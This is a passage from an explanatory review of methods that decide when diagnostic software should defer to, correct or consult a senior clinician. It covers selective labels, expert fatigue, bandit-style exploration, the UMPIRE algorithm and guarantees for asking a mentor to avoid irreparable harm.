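The two kinds of data used to test CoDoC also differ in how completely they show who had the disease. Everyone in the Dhaka analysis had a laboratory test. In the US breast data, 13,780 of 14,148 examinations had no biopsy afterwards, and the researchers counted only a positive biopsy within 120 days as cancer. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked could therefore count as a correct all-clear for the radiologist and a false alarm for an AI that flagged it. This may partly explain why radiologists' sensitivity was 97% in the US data and only 68% in the UK, where follow-up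 lasted 39 months.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because past decisions determined who has a confirmed answer. The memory clinic has this problem too. Suppose the juniors judged 200 patients with good test scores to be normal but had doubts about 20 of them. The senior examined only those 20 and found that 10 were impaired. A model trained only on the 20 would give such patients a 50% probability of impairment, while a model that counts the other 180 as healthy would give 5%. The true rate among the 200 could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because the other 180 were not examined.

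Weighting can correct for this under certain conditions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose between two treatments when each record shows only the result of the treatment the patient received. If similar patients had a 20% chance of getting a treatment, each one who got it counts five times, to make up for the four who didn't.

Their algorithm uses half the records to find the policy with the best weighted results and others that did nearly as well. It abstains on patients for whom a near-best policy disagrees with the best one, so it hands over patients when there is little evidence about how to treat them. It then uses the other half of the records to choose among the resulting policies. They prove that using four times as many records cuts the possible shortfall to roughly a quarter if abstaining is worth slightly more than picking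 a treatment at random. Without that assumption, they prove only that the possible shortfall is halved.

When each patient's chance of treatment is unknown, the algorithm estimates it and also predicts the patient's outcome. The extra error depends on the product of the errors in these two estimates, so moderate errors in both add little to it.

The method has two conditions, and a clinic could easily break both. First, the records must contain everything that influenced the choice and also affects the outcome. This fails if a junior refers the retired teacher because her daughter mentioned that she got lost, but doesn't write it down. Second, every kind of patient must have had some chance of each option. The guarantee weakens quickly as that chance shrinks. If the smallest chance falls from 20% to 5%, the bound on the shortfall becomes 16 times as large. If juniors never referred patients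 with top scores, no weighting can be used to estimate how many of them were ill, so a senior has to examine some.

### Doctors who disagree and biases that carry over

Two seniors may each be consistent but draw the line between "normal" and "mildly impaired" in different places. If the records don't show who made each diagnosis, similar patients will appear with different diagnoses, and the model will give each diagnosis a probability of about 50%. The intermediary would then keep requesting a senior for patients whose diagnosis depends mostly on who is on duty. Recording the senior's name with each diagnosis is an easy way to fix this.

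Having a panel of experts label cases is a more expensive option. In CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays, software labelled most images from the written reports. Three radiologists labelled images from 200 patients by consensus, and eight radiologists labelled those from another 500 for testing. A clinic could likewise use its panel only for the cases on which it tests the model.

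A bias that all the experts share is harder to find, because they don't disagree about it. If every senior tends to miss early impairment in patients with many years of schooling, a model trained on their answers learns to miss it too, and still scores well because their answers are also the standard it is tested against.

Deferral can also make an existing bias worse. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that detect hate speech and offensive language on Twitter, and measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both kinds. It rose to 45 points when the system followed whichever of the two was more confident. The combined system's gap was 15 points when the moderator made more mistakes on the other tweets. Their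 surrogate loss didn't narrow the gap significantly. A clinic therefore has to measure errors by patient group for the whole system, because combining a fair model with fair experts doesn't guarantee fair results.

### Too many cases of one kind

A model's predictions are usually least certain for conditions that were rare in its training data, so it defers those cases more often. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

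That means a person looks at the rare and dangerous cases, which seems desirable, but it also changes the mix of cases the person gets, which can affect accuracy. In the second part of the study, 226 people each classified 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some the mix was even, and for others 90% of the pictures were of one kind. People classified 79% of the smooth galaxies correctly when few were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 62% when nearly all were smooth.

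The opposite happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a balanced mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run, the more likely participants were to be wrong when they switched to the other answer. This analysis was exploratory. The participants were also members of the public who got no feedback, so experienced doctors may react differently.

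The finding still casts doubt on the common assumption that a senior's recorded accuracy, which comes from the ordinary mix of patients, will stay the same for the patients an intermediary selects. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling people that the mix is uneven, which costs nothing.

### Experts who change

Experts' accuracy can also vary within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A deferral rule trained on pooled records uses one average accuracy for the whole day.

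Their system adds a memory to the deferral rule. For each new case, the rule receives the image and whether the doctor's latest checked answer was right. It gets this feedback only for cases it deferred. During training, it learns how a doctor's performance typically declines and recovers, and it then defers less when the doctor is likely to be tired.

On everyday photographs, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated people whose accuracy was modelled on three real annotators. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, though for one of the three the gain was too uncertain to confirm. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC (the chance of ranking an image with a finding above one without it) rose from 0.79 to 0.84. This increase probably overstates the benefit in a hospital, because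 the researchers exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern in a person's accuracy. Removing the feedback lowered performance by at most 0.36 points when the simulated person followed that pattern, and by up to 0.58 points when accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A clinic could therefore get much of the benefit by recording the time of each diagnosis and scheduling difficult cases early.

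The method assumes that only the doctor changes and that the right answers stay the same. If the clinic adopts new criteria for mild impairment, the same senior would no longer give some of the answers in its older records, and the builder has to relabel or discard those records. Records of each doctor's mistakes by the hour could also be used to monitor staff, so Mou and colleagues want them used only for the deferral decision.

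### Starting an intermediary from records

Jarrett and colleagues' intermediary begins with no records, and they leave starting from existing ones to future work. The 2020 surrogate is one way to do this, because its general form works for any set of options with known costs. For a past patient whom the junior got wrong and the model got right, accepting would have cost 1, intervening 0.1 (the earlier cost of interrupting) and requesting 0.6. The surrogate weights each option by how much less it costs than the worst one. The weights are therefore 0, 0.9 and 0.4, so training mostly raises the score for intervening. The junior's diagnosis can be an input, so the rule can learn when to accept it.

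The drawback is that the clinic would have to retrain the rule whenever its costs change. Training a model for the probabilities and calculating the costs separately is more flexible, and a clinic could do that as follows:

1. **Assemble the records.** For each patient, keep only the data available when the junior decided, plus both diagnoses, the names, the times and the reason for any referral. A scan that the senior ordered later would give the answer away.
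2. **Leave unknown answers blank.** If the senior never saw a patient, the record shouldn't say "normal".
3. **Fill some of the gaps at random.** Have a senior examine a random sample of the patients whom juniors cleared, and have two seniors diagnose some of the same patients. If 8 of 100 cleared patients turn out to be misdiagnosed, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%.
4. **Train on the oldest records.** Weight them for the chance of referral, calibrate the model on newer ones, and keep the newest for testing. This order shows whether the model survives changes in staff and criteria.
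5. **Describe the juniors' mistakes.** Build the confusion matrix from patients with both diagnoses, counting the random sample separately, because referred patients are harder than average.
6. **Replay the decision rule on the newest records.** Count the requests, compare errors between patient groups, and look at the mix of cases the seniors would receive.
7. **Mark the kinds of patients with few senior answers.** The intermediary should request a senior for them more often at first, as it continues to learn in use.

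If too few patients have both diagnoses for the fifth step, a small model can estimate where juniors go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tried something similar with 5,000 photographs that people had labelled and 50,000 that had only the correct answer. They trained a model to predict when people err and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. Their system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for one whose parts were trained separately, but it sent 48% of the photographs to a person, while the other sent about 21%. A clinic with few seniors might reasonably prefer the less accurate system.

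The confusion matrix will also go out of date. It describes juniors who worked without the software, and they may become more careful or less careful once they know it is checking them. If the software stores each junior's first diagnosis before showing any advice, the clinic can keep updating the matrix using the patients whom a senior also examines.

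## Learning in use, when only a request reveals the right answer

A model trained on old records still has gaps, and the intermediary has to fill them while the clinic is running. Because it sees the right answer only when it makes a request, its choices about when to ask determine what the model can learn. A poor rule for asking can leave the model wrong indefinitely.

### A mistake that never comes to light

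Jarrett and colleagues use the term *abstentive feedback* for this setting, in which the system receives the right answer only when it abstains and hands the case to the expert. If it accepts the junior's diagnosis of "normal", it gets no confirmation that the patient was normal. If it proposes "mildly impaired" instead, it may observe whether the junior agrees, but not who was right.

The same condition arises elsewhere. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, give the example of a smart speaker that can answer a request itself or send it to a better model on a server, and gets a reliable answer only from the server. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, consider a hospital that can pay for a test or predict from symptoms whether a patient is infected, and prove that the hospital can keep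 its error rate below a chosen limit while it learns.

The model does learn a little under the greedy rule, which picks the option with the lowest expected loss for the current patient. The rule calls the senior when the model is very unsure, and the answer makes the model less unsure about similar patients. The rule starts to fail when the model is wrong but slightly confident.

Suppose the senior would find mild impairment in 70% of highly educated patients with good test scores, such as the retired teacher, but the first few the senior examined happened to be normal. The model now gives "normal" a probability of 0.55. The junior also says "normal", so accepting has an expected loss of 0.45, less than the 0.60 for a request. The intermediary accepts, learns nothing, and does the same for the next such patient.

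Accepting actually causes a loss of 0.70 each time. An intermediary that knew the true figure would propose "mildly impaired", for a loss of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Over 100 such patients, the difference adds up to a regret of 30, or as much harm as 30 wrong diagnoses. Ten requests at the start would have caused a loss only 2 greater than ten correct proposals, and would probably have exposed the mistake.

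The model doesn't even have to be that confident, because with a request at 0.60, the greedy rule stops asking once the junior's answer has a probability above 0.40. The errors that survive are mostly overconfident ones, since underrating an answer leads to requests, and the senior's diagnoses then tend to correct the estimate upward.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, measured how much damage this can do. In their set-up, which has no junior, a language model answers maths or medical-exam questions, and a rule either lets the answer stand or sends the question to an expert who is always right. The model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree. The rule has to learn how often answers at each confidence level are right, and only the expert's replies reveal this.

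One version of the rule relied on the accuracy it had observed so far, so its results depended heavily on early luck. A few correct answers at the start could make a confidence level look reliable, and the rule then stopped checking it. In 100 runs of 100,000 questions with one small language model and one set of maths problems, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1. Runs that sent fewer questions to the expert had higher regret, with a correlation between −0.85 and −0.95 in all nine combinations of language model and question set.

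### Why bandit methods explore in vain

Problems in which a program must act and learn at the same time are often called *bandits*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. Playing the one that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying another may reveal a better one. In contextual bandits, the program also has information about each round, such as a patient's data.

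The memory clinic looks like a bandit problem with five options. For *m* possible diagnoses there are *m* + 2 options: accept, request, and propose each of the *m* diagnoses. Here are the losses for a patient whom the junior has called mildly impaired, with the earlier costs of 0.1 for an interruption and 0.6 for a request:

| Option | Loss if the senior would say "normal" | Loss if "mildly impaired" | Loss if "at risk of dementia" | What the intermediary observes |
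|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept "mildly impaired" | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Propose "normal" | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Nothing |
| Propose "mildly impaired" | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Nothing |
| Propose "at risk of dementia" | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Request | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | The senior's diagnosis |

In a true bandit problem, the last column would contain the loss itself, because a gambler sees the payout after every play. In the clinic, four of the five options don't reveal their own loss, since knowing it would mean knowing whether the diagnosis was right. Methods designed for bandits don't allow for this missing feedback.

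The simplest such method, epsilon-greedy, picks an option at random in a small share of cases. If it does this for 200 of 2,000 patients, spread evenly over the five options, only 40 of those choices are requests. The other 160 patients get a randomly chosen response from which the model learns nothing. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the model for each patient and acts as if it were correct. This also varies the intermediary's choices, but mostly between options from which it learns nothing.

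A third approach, optimism, makes things worse. It assumes that each uncertain option is as good as the evidence plausibly allows. This works well in a casino, because playing an overrated machine soon reveals its true payoff. In the clinic, the uncertain options are accepting and intervening, while the loss from a request is known. For the second patient in the earlier example, the model gave "normal" a probability of 0.36, and the greedy rule called the senior. If plausible versions of the model put that probability anywhere from 0.16 to 0.56, the optimistic rule uses 0.56. The expected loss from proposing "normal" then seems to be 0.44 + 0.10 = 0.54, which is less than the 0.60 for a request, so the rule skips the one request from which the model would have learned something.

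The main rule that Saketos and colleagues propose improves on this method by reversing it. The rule is pessimistic, using the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows. By their formula, if the expert has confirmed all 20 answers checked at some confidence level, the accuracy assumed for that level is still only about 50%. After 100 confirmed answers out of 100, it is 87%. Checking therefore continues until there is good evidence, and a lucky start does little harm.

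With the largest of the three language models, the rule based on observed accuracies had an average regret of 2,237 on questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The pessimistic rule reduced this to 100, and a less cautious variant reduced it to 40. When the researchers increased the number of questions from 10,000 to 100,000, regret grew about tenfold under the observed-accuracy rule and by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4 under the two pessimistic rules.

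### Apple tasting and partial monitoring

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long described a simpler problem of this kind in 1992 and called it apple tasting. A taster has to decide whether each apple is good, and finds out only by biting into it. A taster who wrongly believes green apples are sour never eats one, and so never discovers the mistake.

In apple tasting, the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting it, but biting also counts as judging the apple good, which may be wrong. The intermediary's request is a separate option that always settles the case correctly and always has the same cost. An intermediary can therefore get information without risking a wrong diagnosis, but it has to decide which patients justify the cost.

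Both problems are forms of partial monitoring, in which one table gives the loss for each option and a second gives what the learner observes. Bandits are the special case where the two tables are identical. Jarrett and colleagues use this framework to argue that their problem is harder than a contextual bandit, because what the learner observes is less informative than its own loss. They don't prove a bound on their method's regret, and they leave a full analysis to future work.

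Gangrade and colleagues had already proved limits for a closely related problem. Their program starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and abstains on others. It works as follows:

1. If all the remaining rules agree on a case, the program does what they say.
2. If they disagree, it abstains with a small fixed probability and sees the right answer. It then removes every rule that would have answered wrongly.
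3. Otherwise it gives one of the answers that the remaining rules suggest.

They compare this program with the candidate rule that makes no mistakes and abstains least. Over *T* cases, the number of mistakes and the number of extra abstentions can both grow roughly as the square root of *T*. Raising the chance of abstaining reduces mistakes but adds extra abstentions. Ignoring constants, 10,000 cases might bring 100 mistakes and 100 extra abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions. They prove that no method can improve on these growth rates. They note that applying partial-monitoring theory directly would suggest faster growth, at *T* to the power of two thirds, which is about 460 for 10,000 cases.

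The guarantee may not help much in a memory clinic. Diagnosis is noisy, so a rule that never makes a mistake might have to call the senior for nearly every patient, and the program could do the same without any of its abstentions counting as "extra". The second step is still a good idea, because it makes random requests only where plausible rules disagree.

### Putting a price on an answer

Jarrett and colleagues propose UMPIRE ("uncertainty-modulated policy for intervention and requisition"), which also checks for disagreement but measures how much there is. It keeps the greedy rule and lowers the penalty for a request when the model could learn a lot from the senior's answer.

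UMPIRE needs a probabilistic model, which keeps many versions of itself that fit the diagnoses seen so far, rather than only one. *Mutual information* measures how much the senior's answer for today's patient is expected to reduce the uncertainty about which version is right. It is measured here in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the answer has three possible values, the mutual information is at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

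Calculating this directly would be slow. The intermediary would have to retrain the model three times for every patient, once for each diagnosis the senior might give, and see how much the uncertainty shrank each time. Mutual information is symmetric, however: what the answer would reveal about the versions equals what the versions reveal about the answer. The intermediary can therefore draw a sample of versions and calculate

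information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

where entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the possible diagnoses, measures how spread out a prediction is. For the first patient in the earlier example, suppose there are just two versions, both equally plausible:

| | Normal | Mildly impaired | At risk of dementia | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
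| Version B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

The average entropy of the two versions is 0.83, so the senior's answer carries about 0.93 − 0.83 = 0.10 nats of information. If both versions had predicted 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the average prediction would be the same, but the answer would carry no information. The greedy rule can't distinguish epistemic uncertainty, where the versions disagree, from noise, where they agree on an uncertain prediction.

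The next step turns information into an expected improvement. Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper proves that the answer will reduce the model's average error by at most *g*(*I*), where *I* is the information. The paper writes *g* with a special function, the product logarithm. An equivalent form is

*g*(*I*) = 2*b* × *s*, where *s* is the positive number for which (1 + *s*) ln(1 + *s*) − *s* = *I*

Here 2*b* is the difference between the worst and best possible loss, so 2*b* is 1 if a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0.

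The proof starts from a general inequality that limits how much any average can change, in terms of how far beliefs move. Averaged over the answers the senior might give, that distance is exactly the mutual information. Choosing the best value for the inequality's free constant then gives *g*.

UMPIRE then replaces the price of a request with

discounted price = (1 − κ × *g*(*I*)) × k_req

The constant κ sets the strength of the discount. Jarrett and colleagues choose it so that the penalty for a request falls to zero when the answer carries the maximum information.

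For the first patient, *g*(0.10) is about 0.48. The maximum, *g*(1.10), is about 1.82, so the discount is 0.48/1.82, or 26%, and the cost of calling the senior falls from 0.60 to about 0.44. This is now lower than the cost of accepting (0.65) or intervening (0.55), so UMPIRE calls the senior, whereas the greedy rule would have proposed "normal" to the junior.

The discount affects only the choice. The senior's examination takes as long as before, and the full 0.60 counts towards regret. In this case the clinic loses 0.05 more than the expected loss from intervening, in exchange for one more example to learn from.

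### The algorithm, line by line

1. **Set-up.** The builder chooses the costs, κ and the number of versions to sample, and gives the model one example of each diagnosis.
2. **The patient arrives.** The intermediary reads the patient's data.
3. **The junior decides.** The intermediary records the diagnosis.
4. **The model predicts.** The intermediary samples versions of the model, averages their probabilities and takes the likeliest diagnosis as the model's answer.
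5. **Information.** It calculates how much the sampled versions disagree, using the formula above.
6. **Choice.** It compares the cost of accepting, the cost of intervening and the discounted price of a request, and picks the lowest.
7. **Learning.** After a request, it adds the patient's data and the senior's diagnosis to the training set. After the other two options, the training set stays as it was.
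8. **Result.** The junior's, the model's or the senior's diagnosis becomes final, and the next patient arrives.

The training set never includes a junior's diagnosis, so juniors' mistakes can't corrupt the model.

Early on, the versions disagree about many patients, so the discount on requests is large and UMPIRE makes them often. As the model learns, the versions converge and the discount shrinks, until UMPIRE follows the greedy rule, which is appropriate once there is nothing left to learn.

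UMPIRE can escape the trap described earlier, but only if the versions of its model disagree. For the highly educated patients, accepting "normal" seemed to carry a penalty of 0.45. The discounted penalty for a request drops below that once the versions disagree by about 0.09 nats, which is plausible after only a few examples. If every version is wrong in the same way, the information is zero, so there is no discount and the mistake persists. Jarrett and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of a random request. A clinic should probably do this, since it can't be sure that the versions will disagree wherever the model is unreliable.

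### What the experiments found

Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six data sets. Two contain patient records, one with diagnoses from the Alzheimer's study and the other with the severity of lung disease in people with cystic fibrosis. The other four cover hand postures, signals from a gamma-ray telescope, a lunar-landing game and a set of synthetic points. Each run presented 2,000 cases one by one (500 for the synthetic points), and the researchers repeated it ten times for every rule.

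All the rules used a Gaussian-process classifier, which predicts from similar earlier cases and whose predictions are less certain where there are few of them. The simulated users gave a wrong answer half the time. Tasks with three possible answers had the same costs as the earlier example.

UMPIRE had the lowest regret on all six data sets. The researchers also counted three kinds of poor choice. An *erroneous acceptance* lets a user's mistake stand. An *excessive intervention* interrupts the user when the ideal intermediary would have accepted or called the expert. An *abstention shortfall* is a case where the user and the model were both wrong and the intermediary didn't call the expert. These are the averages for 2,000 Alzheimer's cases:

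| Rule | Erroneous acceptances | Excessive interventions | Abstention shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 305 | 333 | 333 |
| Thompson sampling | 275 | 603 | 379 |
| Pessimistic sampling | 177 | 449 | 275 |
| Greedy plus 10% random requests | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Greedy plus random requests, matched to UMPIRE's number | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

Thompson sampling caused nearly twice as many excessive interventions as the greedy rule, as expected from a method that experiments with the wrong options. The pessimistic rule let fewer mistakes through than the greedy rule but interrupted users more often.

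The comparison with the greedy rule exaggerates how much UMPIRE gains by choosing which cases to ask about. None of the three counts includes unnecessary requests, so a rule that called the expert for everyone would score zero on all of them. The matched rule is a fairer test because the researchers adjusted its random requests after the fact so that it called the expert about as often as UMPIRE did, with a similar pattern over time. UMPIRE still had 30% fewer erroneous acceptances, 38% fewer excessive interventions and 29% fewer shortfalls, so it chose better cases to ask about.

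The advantage was smaller for cystic fibrosis, where UMPIRE had 80 erroneous acceptances and the matched rule had 93. That gap is about as large as the usual variation between runs.

The researchers then removed parts of the method. On the Alzheimer's data, a rule that never called the expert left 706 mistakes uncorrected. Another rule used UMPIRE's measure of information only to set the chance of a request, without weighing the three options against each other. It left 198 mistakes uncorrected, compared with UMPIRE's 90, so knowing which answers are informative isn't enough. On the synthetic data, even rules that doubled their random requests had higher regret than UMPIRE.

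### Noisier experts, cheaper requests and worse users

UMPIRE's advantage shrank when Jarrett and colleagues added noise to the right answers in the synthetic data, because noise makes it harder to separate gaps in the model's knowledge from outcomes nobody could predict. Diagnosis is noisy, especially when it must be made early and with limited information. The researchers therefore expect a smaller advantage in diagnosis, and saw slightly smaller ones on both medical data sets.

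Lowering the penalty for a request, k_req, also reduced the benefit. This matters because the experiments set k_req near the top of its useful range. At 0.1, the greedy rule already collects plenty of answers without a discount. UMPIRE is most useful to a clinic whose senior clinician has very little time.

UMPIRE kept its lead when users were wrong 90% of the time. On the Alzheimer's data, it left 185 mistakes uncorrected, compared with 611 for the greedy rule. It also stayed ahead on the synthetic data when interruptions carried no penalty and when users were always wrong.

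These tests show that UMPIRE can cope with bad users, but they provide little evidence about how it performs with good ones. The telescope task has only two possible answers, so a user who is wrong half the time provides no information, while one who is wrong 90% of the time is very informative because the opposite answer is right 90% of the time. UMPIRE can't exploit this, since its model never uses the user's answer as evidence. The experiments also didn't compare UMPIRE with the obvious alternative, a rule that combines the user's answer with the model's probabilities.

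The simulated users made mistakes at random, regardless of how difficult the case was. Real juniors make more mistakes on difficult patients, and the model is often less accurate on those same patients. The simulation also assumed that users followed every proposal. UMPIRE might still work well in a clinic, but its results would probably differ from those in the simulation.

### What the discount measures

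The theorem gives the discount only limited support, because *g* is an upper bound, not an estimate. For the first patient, the theorem guarantees only that one more diagnosis will reduce the model's average error rate by at most 48 percentage points. The real improvement would usually be tiny. Above about 0.39 nats, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points, which is more than any error rate can fall.

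Rescaling by κ then discards the size of the bound, leaving a curve on which more information always means a larger discount. That property is sensible, but many other curves have it, and the theorem doesn't show that this one gives the lowest regret.

The curve is also steep near zero. An answer that provides 0.01 nats of information gets a discount of 8%, almost a third of the discount for 0.1 nats. For the first patient, about 0.011 nats would be enough to change the decision from "intervene" to "request". Errors in the estimate can therefore change the decision, which may be one reason to sample many versions. In the experiments, performance levelled off at about 64 versions.

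A larger problem is that the discount doesn't depend on how many patients are still to come. Suppose a request is 0.05 worse than intervening for the current patient but reduces the error rate for similar patients by one percentage point. The benefit makes up for the difference after five such patients. The request is therefore worth making in a clinic that expects hundreds of them but not in a pilot that ends tomorrow, yet UMPIRE applies the same discount in both.

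The discount also doesn't depend directly on how common such patients are. The sampled versions may disagree strongly about a patient with a very unusual combination of test results, even if the clinic won't see another one for years. Theorem 1 concerns the average error over all patients, but its bound contains only the information, so it doesn't distinguish common patients from rare ones. A builder could multiply the discount by a rough forecast of how many similar patients will come, or replay old cases with several values of κ and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Replaying works only for past patients whom a senior examined.

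### Since 2022

UMPIRE appears to have no published independent replication, no reported use in a clinic and no public code. The cascade of language models described earlier drew on the 2022 work, but van der Schaar is an author of both papers and the cascade doesn't use UMPIRE's discount. Saketos and colleagues study the same kind of feedback without citing the 2022 paper or testing its method. Their results are independent evidence that a system should ask more often while it is uncertain, but they don't show that UMPIRE's formula is a good way to decide when to ask.

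## Asking experts who are fallible, busy or needed to prevent disaster

UMPIRE assumes that the senior doctor is always right and always free, and that the clinic can make up for a wrong diagnosis by doing better later. Other researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time. Their systems have no junior who decides first, so they choose only between acting and asking the expert, but a builder can apply the same ideas to an intermediary's requests.

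### Mistakes that can't be undone

Ordinary regret adds up losses, so a system can have a good average even if one of its mistakes kills a patient. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead multiply the decisions' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. A system that is 99.9% safe on every decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe. For a 99% chance, it would have to be 99.999% safe each time.

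The system can ask an expert, called a mentor, to show what they would do in the current case. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's. As the number of decisions grows, both the total regret and the share of decisions on which the system asks should approach zero. The mentor may be imperfect, and the guarantee is weaker when the mentor is worse at avoiding catastrophe. The system never learns how risky an action was, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

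Plaut and colleagues first prove that this goal is impossible in general. Suppose every case is a point on a line divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two treatments is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. The system makes a million decisions and asks the mentor 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. If the average risk of a wrong guess is 1 in 40,000, the system's roughly 450,000 wrong guesses leave it about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would certainly have avoided.

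Two conditions together restore the guarantee. The first is *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor took in one case is almost as safe in a similar case as the action the mentor would take there, with the extra risk at most proportional to the difference between the cases. This condition isn't enough alone, because the example in which the guarantee is impossible already meets it.

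The second condition is that the mentor decides by a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules in the class can give every combination of answers. If each rule classifies patients as ill when they score below some cut-off on a test, the class has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can classify the higher-scoring of two patients as ill and the other as healthy. A finite VC dimension is enough if the cases don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. If an adversary may choose each case, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter requirement, and even the class of cut-offs on a continuous score doesn't meet it.

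The algorithm works like this:

1. A standard learning method called Hedge gives every candidate rule a weight, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor about a small random share of cases so that it can keep learning.
2. For each new case, the system draws a rule according to the weights, and the rule proposes an action.
3. The system looks for the most similar case on file in which the mentor chose that action. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts.

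Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly when cases differ on many measurements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions would require about 100,000 questions if cases differ on one measurement, but about 720,000 if they differ on ten. With ten measurements, the limit on regret would still be around 0.5, which is too high to be reassuring. A builder can use the theorem to learn which conditions matter, but not to predict how many questions to expect.

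The 2024 paper left open whether a system could also achieve good results, beyond avoiding disaster, when its actions affect what happens next. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that it can, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their "Heaven or Hell" example shows why the system needs help. One untried action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the system can't tell in advance which is which. Plaut and colleagues compare the system with a mentor who starts from the same place. Some earlier research compared them from wherever the system had ended up, so a system in Hell counted as a success because no action there makes any difference.

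Whether the system asks an expert when it should depends on how the clinic measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably have similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared only sizes might act when it should ask. A clinic whose guidelines contain such cut-offs should therefore treat patients on opposite sides of a cut-off as different, however close their measurements are.

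### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

With stronger assumptions, a system can avoid wrong guesses altogether. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the expert is always right, that cases arrive at random from an unchanging population, and that the cases with a given answer form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the senior has found two patients normal, anyone whose scores lie on the line between theirs must be normal too.

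Suppose the senior has diagnosed eight patients from two test scores. In this drawing, N marks a normal patient, M marks a mildly impaired one, and the lines join patients with the same diagnosis. A, B and C are new patients.

```
Attention score
10 |                   N-----------N
 9 |                   |           |
 8 |                B  |           |
 7 |                   |     A     |
 6 |                   N-----------N
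 5 |                C
 4 | M-----------M
 3 | |           |
 2 | |           |
 1 | |           |
 0 | M-----------M
   +---------------------------------
     0     2     4     6     8     10
               Memory score
```

Patient A is inside the "normal" square, so the system answers "normal" without asking. It asks the senior about B and C, who are outside both squares. If the senior finds B normal, the "normal" shape expands to include B, and the system won't need to ask the senior about later patients in that area.

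This cautious version is never wrong if the assumptions hold, so it doesn't need feedback on its own answers. With one measurement and three possible diagnoses, it makes at most about 55 requests on average in 10,000 cases, and no method can reduce the rate at which requests grow with the number of cases by more than a constant factor. The principle is the same as in Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's 1994 program.

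With *d* measurements, the limit on regret grows as the *d*th power of the logarithm of the number of cases. Language models describe a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nearly every new case falls outside the known shapes. Réveillard and colleagues therefore add a version that guesses when a case is much closer to one shape than to any other. B is 1 point from the "normal" square and about 4.1 from the other. If the builder lets the system answer whenever the nearest shape is at most half as far away as the next, it labels B normal but still asks about C, which is equally far from both.

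The bolder version can make mistakes that go undetected, and its regret has no proven limit. In a test on 1,103 groups of questions from Quora, it had the lowest regret of four methods. However, the researchers reported its result at the threshold that had worked best, which a clinic wouldn't know in advance.

Convexity can also fail in medicine. Very low and very high potassium are both dangerous, so if an expert labels a patient at each extreme "dangerous", the shape that joins them includes everyone with a healthy level. The cautious version would then raise false alarms with complete confidence. A builder who notices the problem can solve it by using separate labels for "too low" and "too high".

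Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, describe a system that asks an expert when its uncertainty about its preferred action exceeds a threshold. Suppose its preferred treatment could plausibly succeed in 50% to 90% of similar patients. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, the system asks the expert, because the range spans 40 points. Once further data narrow the range to between 65% and 80%, it acts alone. They prove that, under their assumptions, any action the system takes alone is worse than the best one by no more than the threshold. Halving the threshold quadruples the limit on the number of questions.

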